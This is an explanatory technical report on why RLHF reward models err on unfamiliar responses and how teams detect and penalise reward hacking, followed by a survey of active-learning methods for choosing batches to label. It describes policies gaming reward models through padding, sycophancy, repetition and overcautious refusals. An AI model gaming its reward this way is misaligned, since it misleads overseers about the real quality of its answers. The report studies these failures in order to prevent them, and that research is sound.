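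Policy training often relies on differences between scores. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) studies training that scores several answers to one prompt and compares each with the group's average. If all the answers share an untested feature, the error it causes cancels. If one answer in four has a unit of the feature and the rest have none, that answer lies 0.75 units from the average in the untested direction. The paper calculates how far the final layer's weights could shift before an answer's score moved from above average to below. This depends on both the answer's margin and the geometry of the features, so a ranking can be safe despite a large width if the margin is large too.

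### Errors close to the data

A reward model can make large errors at small widths when one of the assumptions fails. The clearest case is an embedding that omits something people care about, for example through feature collapse. If an answer with the correct dose and one with a lethal dose have the same embedding, the reward model scores them equally, yet the width for the pair is zero and the bound implies no error. More labels on such pairs would expose the problem, but no weights on the existing features could fix it.

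A misleading feature can be thoroughly covered in training. Suppose people value information, and in each of 100 training pairs one answer is a unit longer than the other and contains one more unit of information. The embedding records length but not information, so the model learns precisely that a unit of length is worth a point. If a policy then pads its answers with three units of empty text, the model scores them three points too high. The width for comparing a padded answer with the unpadded one is 0.3. With 10,000 training pairs the width would be 0.03, but the error would still be three points.

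Distance would have flagged padding if the embedding had recorded both length and information. The training pairs would all differ by (1, 1), one unit of each, whereas padding would be a difference of (3, 0). With the identity matrix added to V, the width for padding is about 2.1, compared with 0.3 for a difference of (3, 3), where the extra length does bring information. A spurious feature therefore escapes detection mainly when the embedding lacks the feature it stands in for, or when the labellers themselves reward length.

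This kind of error is common enough to matter. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists longer answers and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the surface traits that reward models fail to distinguish from quality. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) try to filter out such traits by training a compressed embedding to keep only information that predicts the preference label. But length predicts the label in the example above, so this training would keep it unless the model could find a better predictor.

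Labels can also be wrong where there are plenty of them. Suppose labellers choose between a confident wrong answer and a hesitant correct one in each of 1,000 comparisons, and they choose the confident answer 60 per cent of the time. The model learns this preference with a width of about 0.03. The bound measures how far the model is from the reward that explains the labels, which here is higher for the wrong answer. Random slips do less damage. If labellers press the wrong button 10 per cent of the time, a true gap of 2 shrinks to about 1.4, but the better answer still ranks first.

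How a team stores its labels can make systematic errors worse. Hahami and colleagues point out that standard training turns preferences of 51 per cent and 99 per cent into the same hard label. If the team keeps only the majority verdict on each pair, a 60–40 split in favour of the wrong answer is stored the same way as a unanimous vote for it.

The features may also change during training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the developers of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, could adjust the features along with the final layer. They extend their proof to rewards that are not linear in the parameters, but the new bound contains a term that doesn't shrink to zero however many labels the team collects. They leave open whether a better proof could remove it. Zhang and colleagues instead assume an infinitely wide network, an idealisation in which features barely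 change during training.

A team can avoid using an outdated matrix by computing V from the final features after training stops. But the same labels shaped those features, and the width doesn't include uncertainty about whether those features are the right ones. *RewardUQ* suggests that this matters in practice. Methods that freeze the embedding and estimate uncertainty only in the layers above it benefited significantly when the embedding came from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. When they started from a general-purpose language model, they did worse than methods that also fine-tune the underlying model.

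### How optimisation finds the errors

If a team uses a reward model's average error at each distance on held-out comparisons to predict the model's error during policy training, the prediction will probably be too low. Policy training favours responses with high scores, and some responses score high because the model overestimates them.

Suppose 100 responses are equally good and equally far from the data, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model overestimates the highest-scoring response by about 2.5. With 10,000 such responses to choose from, the average overestimate rises to about 3.9, even though the responses are no farther from the data.

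In the linear model, the search can lead to much larger errors. For a difference chosen in advance, the typical error is s times the width, but for the most overestimated difference of the same width, it is about √m times larger, or 32 times with 1,000 features. If no response were really better than another, a policy that maximised estimated reward at that width would choose this most overestimated difference. A real policy can't produce every possible embedding, so the factor would be smaller. The same √m appears in the constant that Zhu and colleagues derive, because their bound has to cover every pair at once, including any that a search might find.

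Zhu and colleagues also construct a case in which choosing the response with the highest estimated reward keeps failing, however much data is collected. Four responses have true rewards of −0.9, −1, 0 and 0.1. One comparison is between the second and third, and all the others are between the first two. The second response has a 27 per cent chance of beating the third. If it does, the reward model scores a harmful feature shared by the first two responses as good, and the chosen response is usually one of those two, which are at least one point worse than the best response. More comparisons between the first two don't help, because both have the harmful feature, so the expected loss never falls below 0.1.

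Their remedy, called pessimism, is to subtract an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward. In the four-response case, the loss then shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. For language-model training, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that unfamiliar responses become more frequent as a policy trains, and that the reward model judges them less accurately.

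Hahami and colleagues derive a size for the allowance. If the uncertainty about a reward is Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the pessimistic reward is

μ − σ²/(2β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point. They tie the degree of pessimism to the same β for simplicity, though the two could differ. A Bayesian derivation that simply averages over the uncertainty gives the same formula with a plus sign, so uncertainty would make a response more attractive. The case for the minus sign is that policy training seeks out overestimates.

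Pessimism can't correct an error that has a small width. With β = 1 and a standard error of twice the width, the padded answer, whose width is 0.3, incurs a penalty of 0.18 and keeps 2.82 of its three undeserved points. A real improvement worth one point, in a direction with a width of 1.0, has a penalty of 2 and so scores lower than no change. A policy trained this way would keep padding its answers and avoid the improvement.

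## What experiments show about distance and reward-model error

In experiments by Dai and colleagues, a reward model misjudged about 26 per cent of responses whose wording resembled its training data and about 40 per cent of those whose wording did not. This supports the argument that reward models err more on unfamiliar text. But the two groups also differed in other ways, so unfamiliarity may not account for the whole gap.

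### Supported and unsupported responses

Dai and colleagues measure familiarity one token at a time. They train the reward model to also predict the next token in the responses from its preference data. In theory, a token is supported if its probability after the preceding text is above zero. But a language model gives almost every token some tiny probability, so in practice they use a cut-off of 1 in 10,000. A response is unsupported if it contains even one unsupported token.

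Checking a reward model throughout training would require many human judgments, so the researchers instead trained a "gold" reward model with eight billion parameters on 57,000 preference pairs and treated its verdicts as the truth. They used it to relabel 30,000 examples, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they trained a seven-billion-parameter policy against a proxy.

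The team paired each response that the policy generated during training with the original policy's response to the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the proxy and the gold model preferred the same response.

| Training run | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9 | 58.1 |
| 2 | 71.6 | 62.3 |
| 3 | 74.8 | 59.0 |

The proxy was about as accurate on supported responses as on its ordinary test set. On unsupported responses, it lost more than half its advantage over guessing, which would be right 50 per cent of the time.

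The average difference is large, but it is only modestly useful for finding individual errors. If half of the pairs were unsupported, ranking the pairs by support alone would detect the proxy's errors with an AUROC of about 0.58. A team that read 200 unsupported pairs would find about 80 errors, compared with 66 in a random 200.

Part of the gap may come from timing. Unsupported responses become more common as training goes on. By then, training has also had longer to exploit the proxy's errors, so the proxy could overrate later responses even if they were no less familiar than early ones. The averages combine responses from every stage of training, so they can't separate the effect of timing from that of unfamiliarity.

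Length could contribute as well. If each token has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsupported, the chance that a response contains at least one such token is 10 per cent at 100 tokens and 39 per cent at 500. In these experiments, ordinary policy training pushed responses towards the maximum length, so some responses may have counted as unsupported partly because they were long. The policy also sampled at a temperature of 1.2, which makes improbable tokens more common than the model's own probabilities imply.

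The gold model's scores are also open to doubt because it, too, was trained on a limited set of preferences. An unusual response may be as far from its training data as from the proxy's. When the two models score such a response differently, both may be extrapolating, and a person might agree with the proxy's score.

Token probabilities also miss some kinds of unfamiliarity. If the preference data contain no questions about vaccines, a model given such a question may still assign high probability to every word of the answer. The answer then counts as supported, although no label covered the subject. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that unfamiliar prompts need further study.

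### Penalising unsupported tokens

The same paper tests whether a policy does better if training discourages unsupported tokens. In the usual method of policy training, a second network estimates, from the text so far, the reward the finished response will get. When the latest token is unsupported, Dai and colleagues set the target for this estimate to −15, which is lower than any reward they expect, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. Scores for responses made only of supported tokens don't change, whereas subtracting an allowance for uncertainty lowers the scores of familiar responses too.

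With all three proxy sizes, the gold reward kept rising under this method. Under most of the alternatives, the proxy reward rose while the gold reward eventually fell.

They also ran a test without a gold model. They trained a seven-billion-parameter reward model on the original preference labels, then trained policies against it. GPT-4o compared each policy's responses with the starting policy's, and the table shows the percentage of comparisons each policy won.

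| Training method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 50.8 | 46.8 |
| Lowest score from several reward models | 53.2 | 51.8 |
| Penalty on unsupported tokens | 57.5 | 61.5 |

Ordinary training left the policy slightly worse than it started, although its reward-model score kept rising. Using the lowest of several scores limited the decline but brought little improvement. Reward models trained on the same data can all overrate the same response, so agreement among them doesn't prove they are right.

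The penalty's success is indirect evidence that the reward model erred more on unsupported responses. But avoiding improbable tokens may also improve the text directly, by removing stray words produced by random sampling.

The penalty treats a useful rare token like a harmful one. If a correct answer names a drug that never appears in the preference data, one improbable fragment of the name could incur as large a penalty as a burst of gibberish. A good language model may still assign the name a reasonable probability, but the risk is greatest for the rare subjects on which the health service most needs good answers.

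Zhang, Ton and colleagues use last-layer uncertainty, which is closer to a Mahalanobis distance than the penalty Dai and colleagues use. Dai and colleagues argue that such estimates may fail on unfamiliar responses and can distort the scores of familiar ones, but they did not compare the two methods experimentally.

They compared the support penalty with the most common safeguard, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which penalises the policy for shifting its token probabilities away from those of the starting policy. Policies trained with the KL penalty began to lose gold reward while still fairly close to the start, whereas the policy with the support penalty kept improving at greater distances. Distance from the starting policy is therefore a poor substitute for distance from the reward model's training data. A policy can change a great deal and still write the kinds of responses that the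 reward model learned to judge.

### Distance in a compressed embedding

Miao and colleagues measured distance inside InfoRM, a reward model that compresses each response before scoring it. A language model reads the prompt and response and outputs the mean and standard deviation of 128 or 256 bell curves. InfoRM draws a random value from each curve, and a small network converts those values into a reward.

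Training favours accurate predictions of people's choices, but it also charges for the information that passes through the random step. For a number with mean m and variance v, the charge is

½(m² + v − 1 − ln v)

multiplied by a weight, for which Miao and colleagues recommend 0.1. A number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every response costs nothing, but it carries no information either. Suppose InfoRM instead gives one number a mean of 2 for the better response in a pair and −2 for the worse one, with a variance of 0.1 for both. The charge is 2.70 for each response, or 0.54 for the pair after weighting. InfoRM gains from using the number only if this raises the predicted chance of the correct choice from 50 per cent to at least 86 per cent. Training therefore tends to remove details that don't help predict preferences. Researchers call this arrangement an information bottleneck.

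Miao and colleagues took their reference set of responses from the supervised model, which is the policy before any training against a reward model. They measured the Mahalanobis distance from that set to the policy's responses after training, and had GPT-4 label which of those later responses showed reward hacking.

Across four language models of seven or eight billion parameters and 15 datasets, hacked responses consistently lay much farther from the reference set than other responses did. In a comparison on one model and one dataset, the groups overlapped heavily in Euclidean distance, and cosine distance was close to zero for all of them. Neither measure accounts for the reference set's covariance, which may be why they did worse.

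The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability, which is used to track reward hacking during training, is the share of a policy's responses with a p-value below 0.01. The p-values come from the Gaussian formula, so in 128 dimensions a response counts as an outlier when its squared distance exceeds about 168.

Even if the policy is identical to the supervised model, about 1 per cent of its responses should be outliers. In the experiments, the share of outliers was low early in training and rose sharply as hacked responses appeared.

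The outlier share in InfoRM's embedding can help a team decide when to stop training. Miao and colleagues used it to choose the stopping point for a policy trained against an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 rated that policy's responses above those of an otherwise similar policy trained with the KL penalty. A team could therefore keep its usual reward model and train InfoRM only as a monitor.

The false-alarm rate may be higher than the expected 1 per cent. To make the reference embeddings look more Gaussian, the researchers keep only those inside a high-probability region. Discarding the extremes shrinks the measured spread, so more than 1 per cent of ordinary responses will probably have p-values below 0.01. The researchers also apply a mapping intended to make hacked responses stand out. Scoring held-back supervised responses, without discarding any, would give the actual false-alarm rate.

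Miao and colleagues also penalised distance during training by subtracting a multiple of each response's Mahalanobis distance from its reward. For all four models, GPT-4 compared policies trained with and without the penalty, using InfoRM in both cases. On harmlessness prompts, policies with the penalty won 35 to 44 per cent of comparisons and lost 16 to 20 per cent, with the rest tied. On helpfulness prompts, they won 26 to 32 per cent and lost 19 to 28 per cent.

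The distance penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was clearest on helpfulness, where it won 51 to 62 per cent of comparisons and lost 13 to 17 per cent. The difference on harmlessness was much smaller. These results fit the explanation that the KL penalty restricts useful changes along with harmful ones. Policies trained with the distance penalty also had very few outliers, but this isn't independent evidence of less hacking, because training had penalised the same distance used to identify outliers.

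### What the outliers represent

The instructions for GPT-4 defined hacking as severe repetition, excessive caution about ordinary questions, or extensive drift from the question. These failures affect much of a response, so they should be easier to detect than a wrong dose in a well-written answer, an error the instructions didn't cover. Miao and colleagues cite earlier work to argue that GPT-4's labels align closely with human judgement. Even if the labels are accurate, they don't show that the reward model made a mistake, because an overcautious refusal counts as hacked whether its reward was high or low.

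The reference set also differs from the reward model's training data. The supervised models were trained on ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, while the reward models were trained on preference data published by Anthropic, an AI company. A response could be unusual for the supervised model but similar to thousands of responses in the preference data, or the reverse.

Miao and colleagues argue that distance from supervised outputs still tracks the reward model's uncertainty. If both responses in every preference pair are independent draws from the supervised model, the covariance of their differences is twice the covariance of single responses, so the distance has the same form as the error bound for a linear reward model. This condition didn't hold in the experiments, because other models wrote Anthropic's responses.

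Two answers to the same prompt aren't independent. Suppose one coordinate mostly reflects the subject and has a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8 between paired answers. The difference between paired answers then has a variance of 0.4 in that coordinate, instead of the 2 it would have if they were independent. The labels therefore contain only a fifth as much information about that coordinate as the distance implies.

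The most serious limit for a team with an existing reward model is that outliers in a standard model's embedding didn't reliably correspond to hacked responses. Miao and colleagues conclude that their outlier measure and distance penalty apply only to InfoRM's compressed embedding.

The InfoRM paper uses t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions, to illustrate how its model differs from a standard reward model. t-SNE keeps near neighbours together but can distort larger distances, so Mahalanobis distance in the standard model might do better or worse than the plot suggests. Still, a team shouldn't expect to get InfoRM's results by applying the same formula to a standard reward model.

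The experiments are good evidence that a purpose-built embedding can detect gross failures across many subjects, but much weaker evidence that reward models err more on responses farther from their training data.

### Closer responses and more hacking

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report the opposite pattern, with more hacking in policies whose responses began closer to the reward model's training data. They trained versions of Qwen3-14B, an open language model, on preference pairs using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which adjusts the policy from people's choices without a separate reward model. They tried three values of β, a setting that controls how strongly training holds the policy to its starting point.

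They then trained each version further on school math problems. The reward was the average score from three smaller reward models trained on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The measure of true quality was whether the final answer was correct.

In the table, distance is the cosine distance between a response's embedding and the average embedding of a sample of UltraFeedback responses. Disagreement is the standard deviation of the three reward models' scores. Damage is how far the reward-model score outpaced accuracy, summed over the second stage of training.

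| β | Distance | Disagreement | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | About 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | In between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | About 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The policy with the smallest distance had almost five times as much damage as the one with the largest. Disagreement rose with damage, so on these figures it would have been a better warning sign than distance.

This is weak evidence against distance. Three policies can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated quantities would have a perfect rank correlation in a given direction one time in six. The difference in distance is also small, corresponding to angles of about 34.4 and 33.2 degrees from the average embedding.

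Sahoo and colleagues measured the distances before the second stage of training, so the measurements don't cover the hacked responses. The second stage also penalized each policy for moving away from its starting policy, and the penalty's multiplier, β, was nearly eight times as large in the most restricted run as in the least restricted one. A stronger penalty should normally reduce hacking, which makes the result more surprising, but the difference in β also means that the runs differed in more than their starting distance.

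Distance from an average is a crude measure of familiarity because the average can lie in a gap between clusters, as it did with the drug and diet answers. UltraFeedback covers many subjects, while every response in this test was about school mathematics. A reader can't tell whether 0.17 is close or far without knowing the usual distance for UltraFeedback's own responses.

The damage measure may have a more serious problem. At each step, Sahoo and colleagues divide the reward-model score and the accuracy by their starting values, then subtract the accuracy ratio from the score ratio. They count only positive differences as damage. In the run with the lowest β, the difference fell to about −3 million, which suggests that a starting value was almost zero.

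If accuracy started at exactly zero, the formula would divide later accuracy by about 0.00000012, a constant that prevents division by zero. A later accuracy of 36 per cent would give a ratio of 3 million, and the measure would show no damage at that step, however much the policy was exploiting the reward models. The policy with the lowest reported damage may have got that result partly because of this calculation.

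Sahoo and colleagues' explanation is also inconsistent. They report in one passage that higher β put responses closer to the reward model's training data, but say in the conclusion that it pushed them away. They state in a proposition that higher β makes the policy's output less varied, but derive the opposite in the proof. The measured variety hardly changed, with an entropy of 0.81 to 0.82 at all three settings. They also interpret negative differences as a sign that the reward models overestimate quality, although their formula implies that accuracy grew faster than the reward-model score.

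Even accurate averages for three policies wouldn't show whether distance identifies bad responses within a policy. The pattern between groups can differ from the pattern within them, as with the summaries of articles from different sources.

### What a decisive test would record

A stronger test would measure distance and reward-model error on the same pairs of responses, with verdicts from people. It would also record other properties that change during training and could cause errors by themselves.

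| Record for each pair | Reason |
|---|---|
| Verdicts from several qualified people | A gold model or GPT-4 may share the reward model's mistakes |
| Distance from the reward model's own training data, for each response and for the difference between them | Two unfamiliar responses can differ in a familiar way |
| Reward-model scores | A small gap between scores already signals likely error |
| Length and format | Both can affect distance and reward |
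| Stage of policy training | Later responses have had more chance to exploit errors |

The difference between a reward model's scores for two responses already implies how often the model ranks such pairs wrongly, which is about 45 per cent of the time for a difference of 0.2 and about 5 per cent for a difference of 3. If, among pairs with a difference of 3, the model were wrong on 20 per cent of those far from its training data but only 3 per cent of those near it, distance would help find errors that the scores alone would miss.

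To separate unfamiliarity from the effects of policy training, the test should include responses that were not optimised for the reward model, such as those from other language models or from people writing on unusual subjects. If the reward model made errors on these as often as on the trained policy's responses at the same distance, that would suggest unfamiliarity causes most of the errors. If it made errors much less often, optimisation would be the more likely cause.

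The test should also cover larger reward models, since none in these experiments had more than about eight billion parameters.

Distinguishing an AUROC of 0.58 from chance takes a manageable number of verdicts. If a third of the pairs are wrong, the standard error is about 0.06 with 100 pairs, which is too large, and about 0.02 with 1,000, which is small enough. At 200 answers a day, the health service's experts could read 1,000 pairs in ten days, but they would need another 1,000 for each subject or stage of training they wanted to assess separately.

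## Choosing a batch to label by coverage or by representativeness

The 200 answers with the highest novelty scores often make a poor batch for training a reward model, because many of them can be near-copies of one another. Suppose the health service's model answers 150 questions in verse one day. All 150 answers are far from anything the experts have reviewed, so they could fill three quarters of the batch. The reward model would learn something about medical advice in verse from the first few verdicts, but little more from the rest.

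This wouldn't happen if the team labelled one answer at a time, because the other poems would score lower once the first was added to the reference set. Teams use batches because several experts read at once and retraining a model after every verdict is too slow. But a distance score doesn't depend on the verdict, so software can build a varied batch before anyone starts reading. After selecting each answer, it can add that answer to the reference set and rescore the others.

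Batches chosen by uncertainty also contain too many similar examples. Sener and Savarese (2017), in *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that such batches trained image classifiers less well than random batches, which they attribute to similar images within each batch. Better estimates of uncertainty didn't solve the problem, since random selection still did better in a test that used the true labels to sample images in proportion to the classifier's actual error. They didn't test novelty scores, but a fixed ranking by novelty has the same weakness.

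### Farthest-first selection

Sener and Savarese propose choosing a batch so that no example in the pool is far from a labelled one. If s is the set of labelled examples, including the new batch, the covering radius is

δ = maxᵢ minⱼ∈ₛ d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Choosing a batch by coverage means picking b new examples to label so that the largest distance from any example in the pool to its nearest labelled example is as small as possible.

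Finding the best batch can take impractically long, so a greedy rule approximates it. The software selects the example farthest from its nearest labelled one, treats it as labelled, updates the distances and repeats until it has selected b examples. Each distance is a nearest-neighbour novelty score with k = 1. The resulting radius is at most twice the smallest possible. The method is called core-set selection, since a core-set is a small subset that trains a model nearly as well as the whole collection.

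The reason to want a small radius is a bound on the model's average loss over the pool, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. With probability at least 1 − γ, this average is at most

δ(λ₁ + λ₂LC) + √(L² log(1/γ) / 2n)

Here n is the size of the pool, C is the number of classes and L is the largest possible loss. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ limit how quickly the loss and the true class probabilities can change with distance. The proof assumes that the model fits every labelled example perfectly. A new label lowers the bound only if it reduces the radius.

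The bound is too loose to predict a model's actual loss. For the networks that Sener and Savarese analyse, λ₁ includes a factor of α raised to the number of layers, where α limits the total weight entering any unit. With ten classes, 16 layers and an α of 2, λ₁ is about 20,000, but the loss in their proof can't exceed about 1.4. The experiments are better evidence for the method. Core-set selection beat random selection and every other method tested on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers.

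Sener and Savarese also tried a solver that improves on the greedy batch and can leave up to one example in 10,000 uncovered. It took about six minutes to choose 5,000 images, compared with under two for the greedy rule, and led to slightly better accuracy.

### Selection from dense regions

Farthest-first selection tends to pick outliers first, since they are far from everything else. Yehuda, Dekel and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning Through a Covering Lens*, show this on 600 artificial points, where the first five choices are all outliers. Their alternative, ProbCover, fixes a radius and tries to maximise coverage, which is the share of the pool within that radius of at least one labelled example.

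ProbCover embeds the pool and records which examples lie within a fixed radius of each other. It removes the examples that labelled ones already cover. It then repeatedly selects the example that would cover the most of those remaining and removes the ones it covers. This greedy procedure achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the best possible coverage.

The method has a bound of its own, for a classifier that gives each new example the label of its nearest labelled neighbour:

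error ≤ (1 − coverage) + (1 − purity)

Purity is the chance that all examples within the radius of a randomly drawn example share its label. With 70 per cent coverage and 95 per cent purity, the error is at most 35 per cent. A larger radius raises coverage but lowers purity. To choose a radius without labels, Yehuda and colleagues sort the pool into as many clusters as there are classes, treat the clusters as labels, and take the largest radius that keeps at least 95 per cent purity.

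That purity estimate could mislead a team labelling answers as right or wrong. If answers with correct and lethal doses have similar embeddings, they will probably fall in the same cluster, so the estimated purity could be high when the true purity is low. Covering most of the pool would then do little to locate the errors.

TypiClust, from Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, aims instead for representativeness, meaning that each chosen example should be typical of a dense part of the pool. It first learns an embedding from the unlabelled pool. If the team has L labels and wants B more, it then divides the pool into L + B clusters, which guarantees at least B clusters without a label. From each of the B largest unlabelled clusters, it selects the most typical example, where

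typicality = 1 / (average distance to the 20 nearest neighbours)

The clustering is essential because the most typical examples in a pool are often close together. When Hacohen and colleagues skipped this step, many of the chosen photographs looked like the same image. Ranking by typicality alone therefore produces near-duplicates, just as ranking by novelty does.

### A pool of six answers

Suppose each answer's embedding is a single number, the pool has answers at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and only the answer at 0 has a label. Farthest-first selection first picks the answer at 20, which is 20 units from the only labeled answer. The answer at 4 is then the farthest from its nearest labeled answer, so the method picks it next.

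ProbCover with a radius of 1 starts with 0 and 1 covered. Selecting 3 would newly cover 2, 3 and 4, and no other choice would newly cover more than two answers, so ProbCover picks 3. It then picks 20, the only answer left uncovered.

| Method | Choices, in order | Answers within 1 unit of a label after one choice | After two choices | Covering radius after two choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farthest-first | 20, 4 | 3 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 2 |
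| ProbCover, radius 1 | 3, 20 | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 |

The greedy farthest-first rule guarantees a radius at most twice the best possible, and its radius of 2 here reaches that limit. The rule still avoids near-duplicates. If the pool also contained an answer at 21, a fixed novelty ranking would put 21 and 20 at the top, while farthest-first selection would pick 21 and then 4.

If the team can label only one more answer, the better choice depends on where the errors are. Suppose the answers at 2, 3 and 4 are wrong and the others are sound, and a classifier gives each answer the verdict of the nearest labelled one. With a label at 3, it judges five of the six answers correctly and misjudges only 20. With a label at 20, it gets only three right, because it treats 2, 3 and 4 as sound. But if 20 is the only wrong answer, labelling it makes all six judgments correct, while labelling 3 leaves the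 error undetected.

Labelling 3 is therefore better when the team knows little about the common answers and expects future answers to resemble the pool. Labelling 20 is better when the model already judges common answers well and the remote answer represents a real subject, especially if mistakes on that subject are harmful. If 20 is a garbled answer unlike anything the model will write again, its label is almost useless for training.

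TypiClust can also choose an outlier. To add one label, it would divide these six answers into two clusters, one with 0 to 4 and one with only 20. The larger cluster already has a label, so it would select 20. The published implementation avoids this by dropping clusters with fewer than five members.

### Small and large label budgets

Typical examples help most when a team has few labels, and unusual ones become more useful as labels accumulate. Yehuda and colleagues compared ProbCover with core-set selection at three budgets on CIFAR-10.

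| Labels | ProbCover | Core-set |
|---|---|---|
| 100 chosen from the start | Better than core-set | Worse than ProbCover |
| 1,000 already labelled, 1,000 chosen | Significantly better than random | No significant gain over random |
| 5,000 already labelled, 5,000 chosen | The least effective | Better than random |

The gains from typical examples can be very large at the smallest budgets. Hacohen and colleagues used TypiClust to choose ten CIFAR-10 images to label, then trained a classifier on those ten and the remaining unlabelled images. The classifier reached 93.2 per cent accuracy, which they describe as an improvement of 39.4 per cent over random selection. Random selection would have reached about 54 per cent if the improvement is in percentage points, or about 67 per cent if it is relative. TypiClust also beat random selection by a large margin with 300 labels on CIFAR-100 and 1,000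 on TinyImageNet. The other selection methods they tested did no better than random.

A model trained on very few labels may estimate its uncertainty poorly, but this can't fully explain why selecting the most uncertain examples works badly at small labeling budgets. Hacohen and colleagues took uncertainty estimates from a second network trained on all of CIFAR-10. Selecting the most uncertain images by these estimates still worked badly at small budgets, though it worked well at large ones.

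The evidence for choosing unusual examples at large budgets is more modest. *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) reversed TypiClust to pick the least typical example each time. This beat random selection at large budgets but didn't match the best methods. The reversed version did badly at small budgets in the tests by Hacohen and colleagues, so a rule that hurts early in labeling can help later.

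Hacohen and colleagues explain the change with a pool divided into an easy region and a hard one. A share p of the pool is in the easy region. If E(m) is the error after m labels, the total error is

p·E(m₁) + (1 − p)·E(αm₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of labels in the easy and hard regions, and α is how much a label in the hard region is worth relative to one in the easy region. Their example uses E(m) = e^−m, p = 0.8 and α = 0.1. If labels have so far been spread at random, the benefit of a little extra labelling in each region is as follows.

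| Labels so far | Error reduction per label, easy region | Error reduction per label, hard region |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.016 |

At the start, an extra label in the easy region is about 18 times as useful as one in the hard region. Labels in the hard region become more useful after about 4.7 labels, and are about 61 times as useful after ten. Real models need far more labels than this, so only the shift from easy to hard applies to them.

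The model assumes that labels in one region don't reduce error in the other, and that enough labels would eliminate the error in both. If α were zero, labels in the hard region would not reduce error there, and the switch would never happen.

*A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) gives a broader explanation, that different sources of error dominate at different labeling budgets. It argues that choosing representative examples helps while the model's uncertainty estimates are unreliable, choosing for coverage is often most effective at low to middling budgets, and choosing by uncertainty usually works best at higher budgets.

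A team can't easily tell which stage it has reached because, as *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) points out, the same number of labels can be many for one dataset and model but few for another. The paper proposes a method that shifts gradually from coverage to uncertainty, and reports that this method beat all the others tested on five image collections, with both few and many labels.

The low-budget experiments by Hacohen and colleagues mostly used one to ten labels per class in each round, but free text has no obvious equivalent of a class, so a test is needed to tell whether a labeling budget is small. Two hundred verdicts spread over hundreds of medical subjects is probably a small budget for a new reward model, but it may be a large one for a model already trained on millions of general preferences, which could already score the common cases well.

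### Outliers that a model cannot learn

Selecting unusual examples can fail however many examples people label, if the model can't learn from them. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. They used five models and four datasets, and started with between 5 and 50 per cent of the pool labelled. Apart from a slight gain in one setting, the methods did no better than random selection, and some did worse.

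To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and tracked its confidence in the correct answer to each question. For 25 to 30 per cent of the questions, confidence stayed low throughout training and hardly varied. The researchers examined 100 hard questions from each of two datasets, and all of them fell into recognisable groups. Some required reading words in the image, some needed outside knowledge, such as the meaning of a symbol on a car, and others were ambiguous, such as "what is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things.

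Karamcheti and colleagues call these groups collective outliers. An uncertainty score favours such questions because the model can't answer them. Core-set selection also keeps choosing them, because the model never learns a useful embedding for them, so each one still looks different from the labelled examples even after others in its group have been labelled. The allowance for outliers in Sener and Savarese's solver wouldn't help much, because in a pool of 400,000 questions it would exclude at most 40, and these groups contain at least 100,000.

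When the researchers removed half of the pool, mostly collective outliers, the selection methods became two to three times as efficient as random selection. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. This is good evidence that the outliers caused much of the problem, but a team couldn't use this method in advance, because identifying the outliers required labels for the whole pool. Removing half also took out some examples that weren't outliers, so some of the gain may have come from making the pool easier in other ways.

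Whether a group of examples is learnable depends on the model. Many current models can read words in a photograph, so that group would no longer be a problem for them. Ambiguous questions are harder to fix. In the health service, the right dose may depend on a patient's kidney function, which appears in the records but not in the conversation. Experts who check the records could approve one answer and reject a nearly identical one, and the reward model could not learn to predict their verdicts from the text alone, however many labels it had.

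A team can limit the waste by labelling a few answers from an unfamiliar group, retraining, and checking whether predictions improve on other answers from the same group. If they don't, the team should supply the missing information or change the model before labelling more. Selecting typical examples does not fully prevent the waste, because a group that makes up a quarter of the pool can form dense clusters of its own.

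### Spread in preference labelling

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, tested whether more varied batches reduce the number of preference labels that a model needs. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a measure of spread to a measure of uncertainty. It scores a prompt x with two responses as

U + β(log D(x) − ψ(n + 1)/d)

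U measures disagreement among several small preference models that share one language model's embeddings. If one of two models gives a response a 90 per cent chance of winning and the other gives it 10 per cent, U is about 0.53 bits. If both give it 50 per cent, U is zero because their predictions match.

The rest of the score measures how much the prompt would add to the spread of the labelled set. D(x) is twice the distance to the prompt's k-th nearest neighbour, so it is large in sparse regions. Here n is the number of labelled prompts within a distance of half D(x), d is the number of dimensions, and ψ grows roughly like a logarithm. Each time the method selects a prompt, it raises n for that prompt's neighbours, which makes them less likely to enter the same batch. The weight β controls how much spread affects the score.

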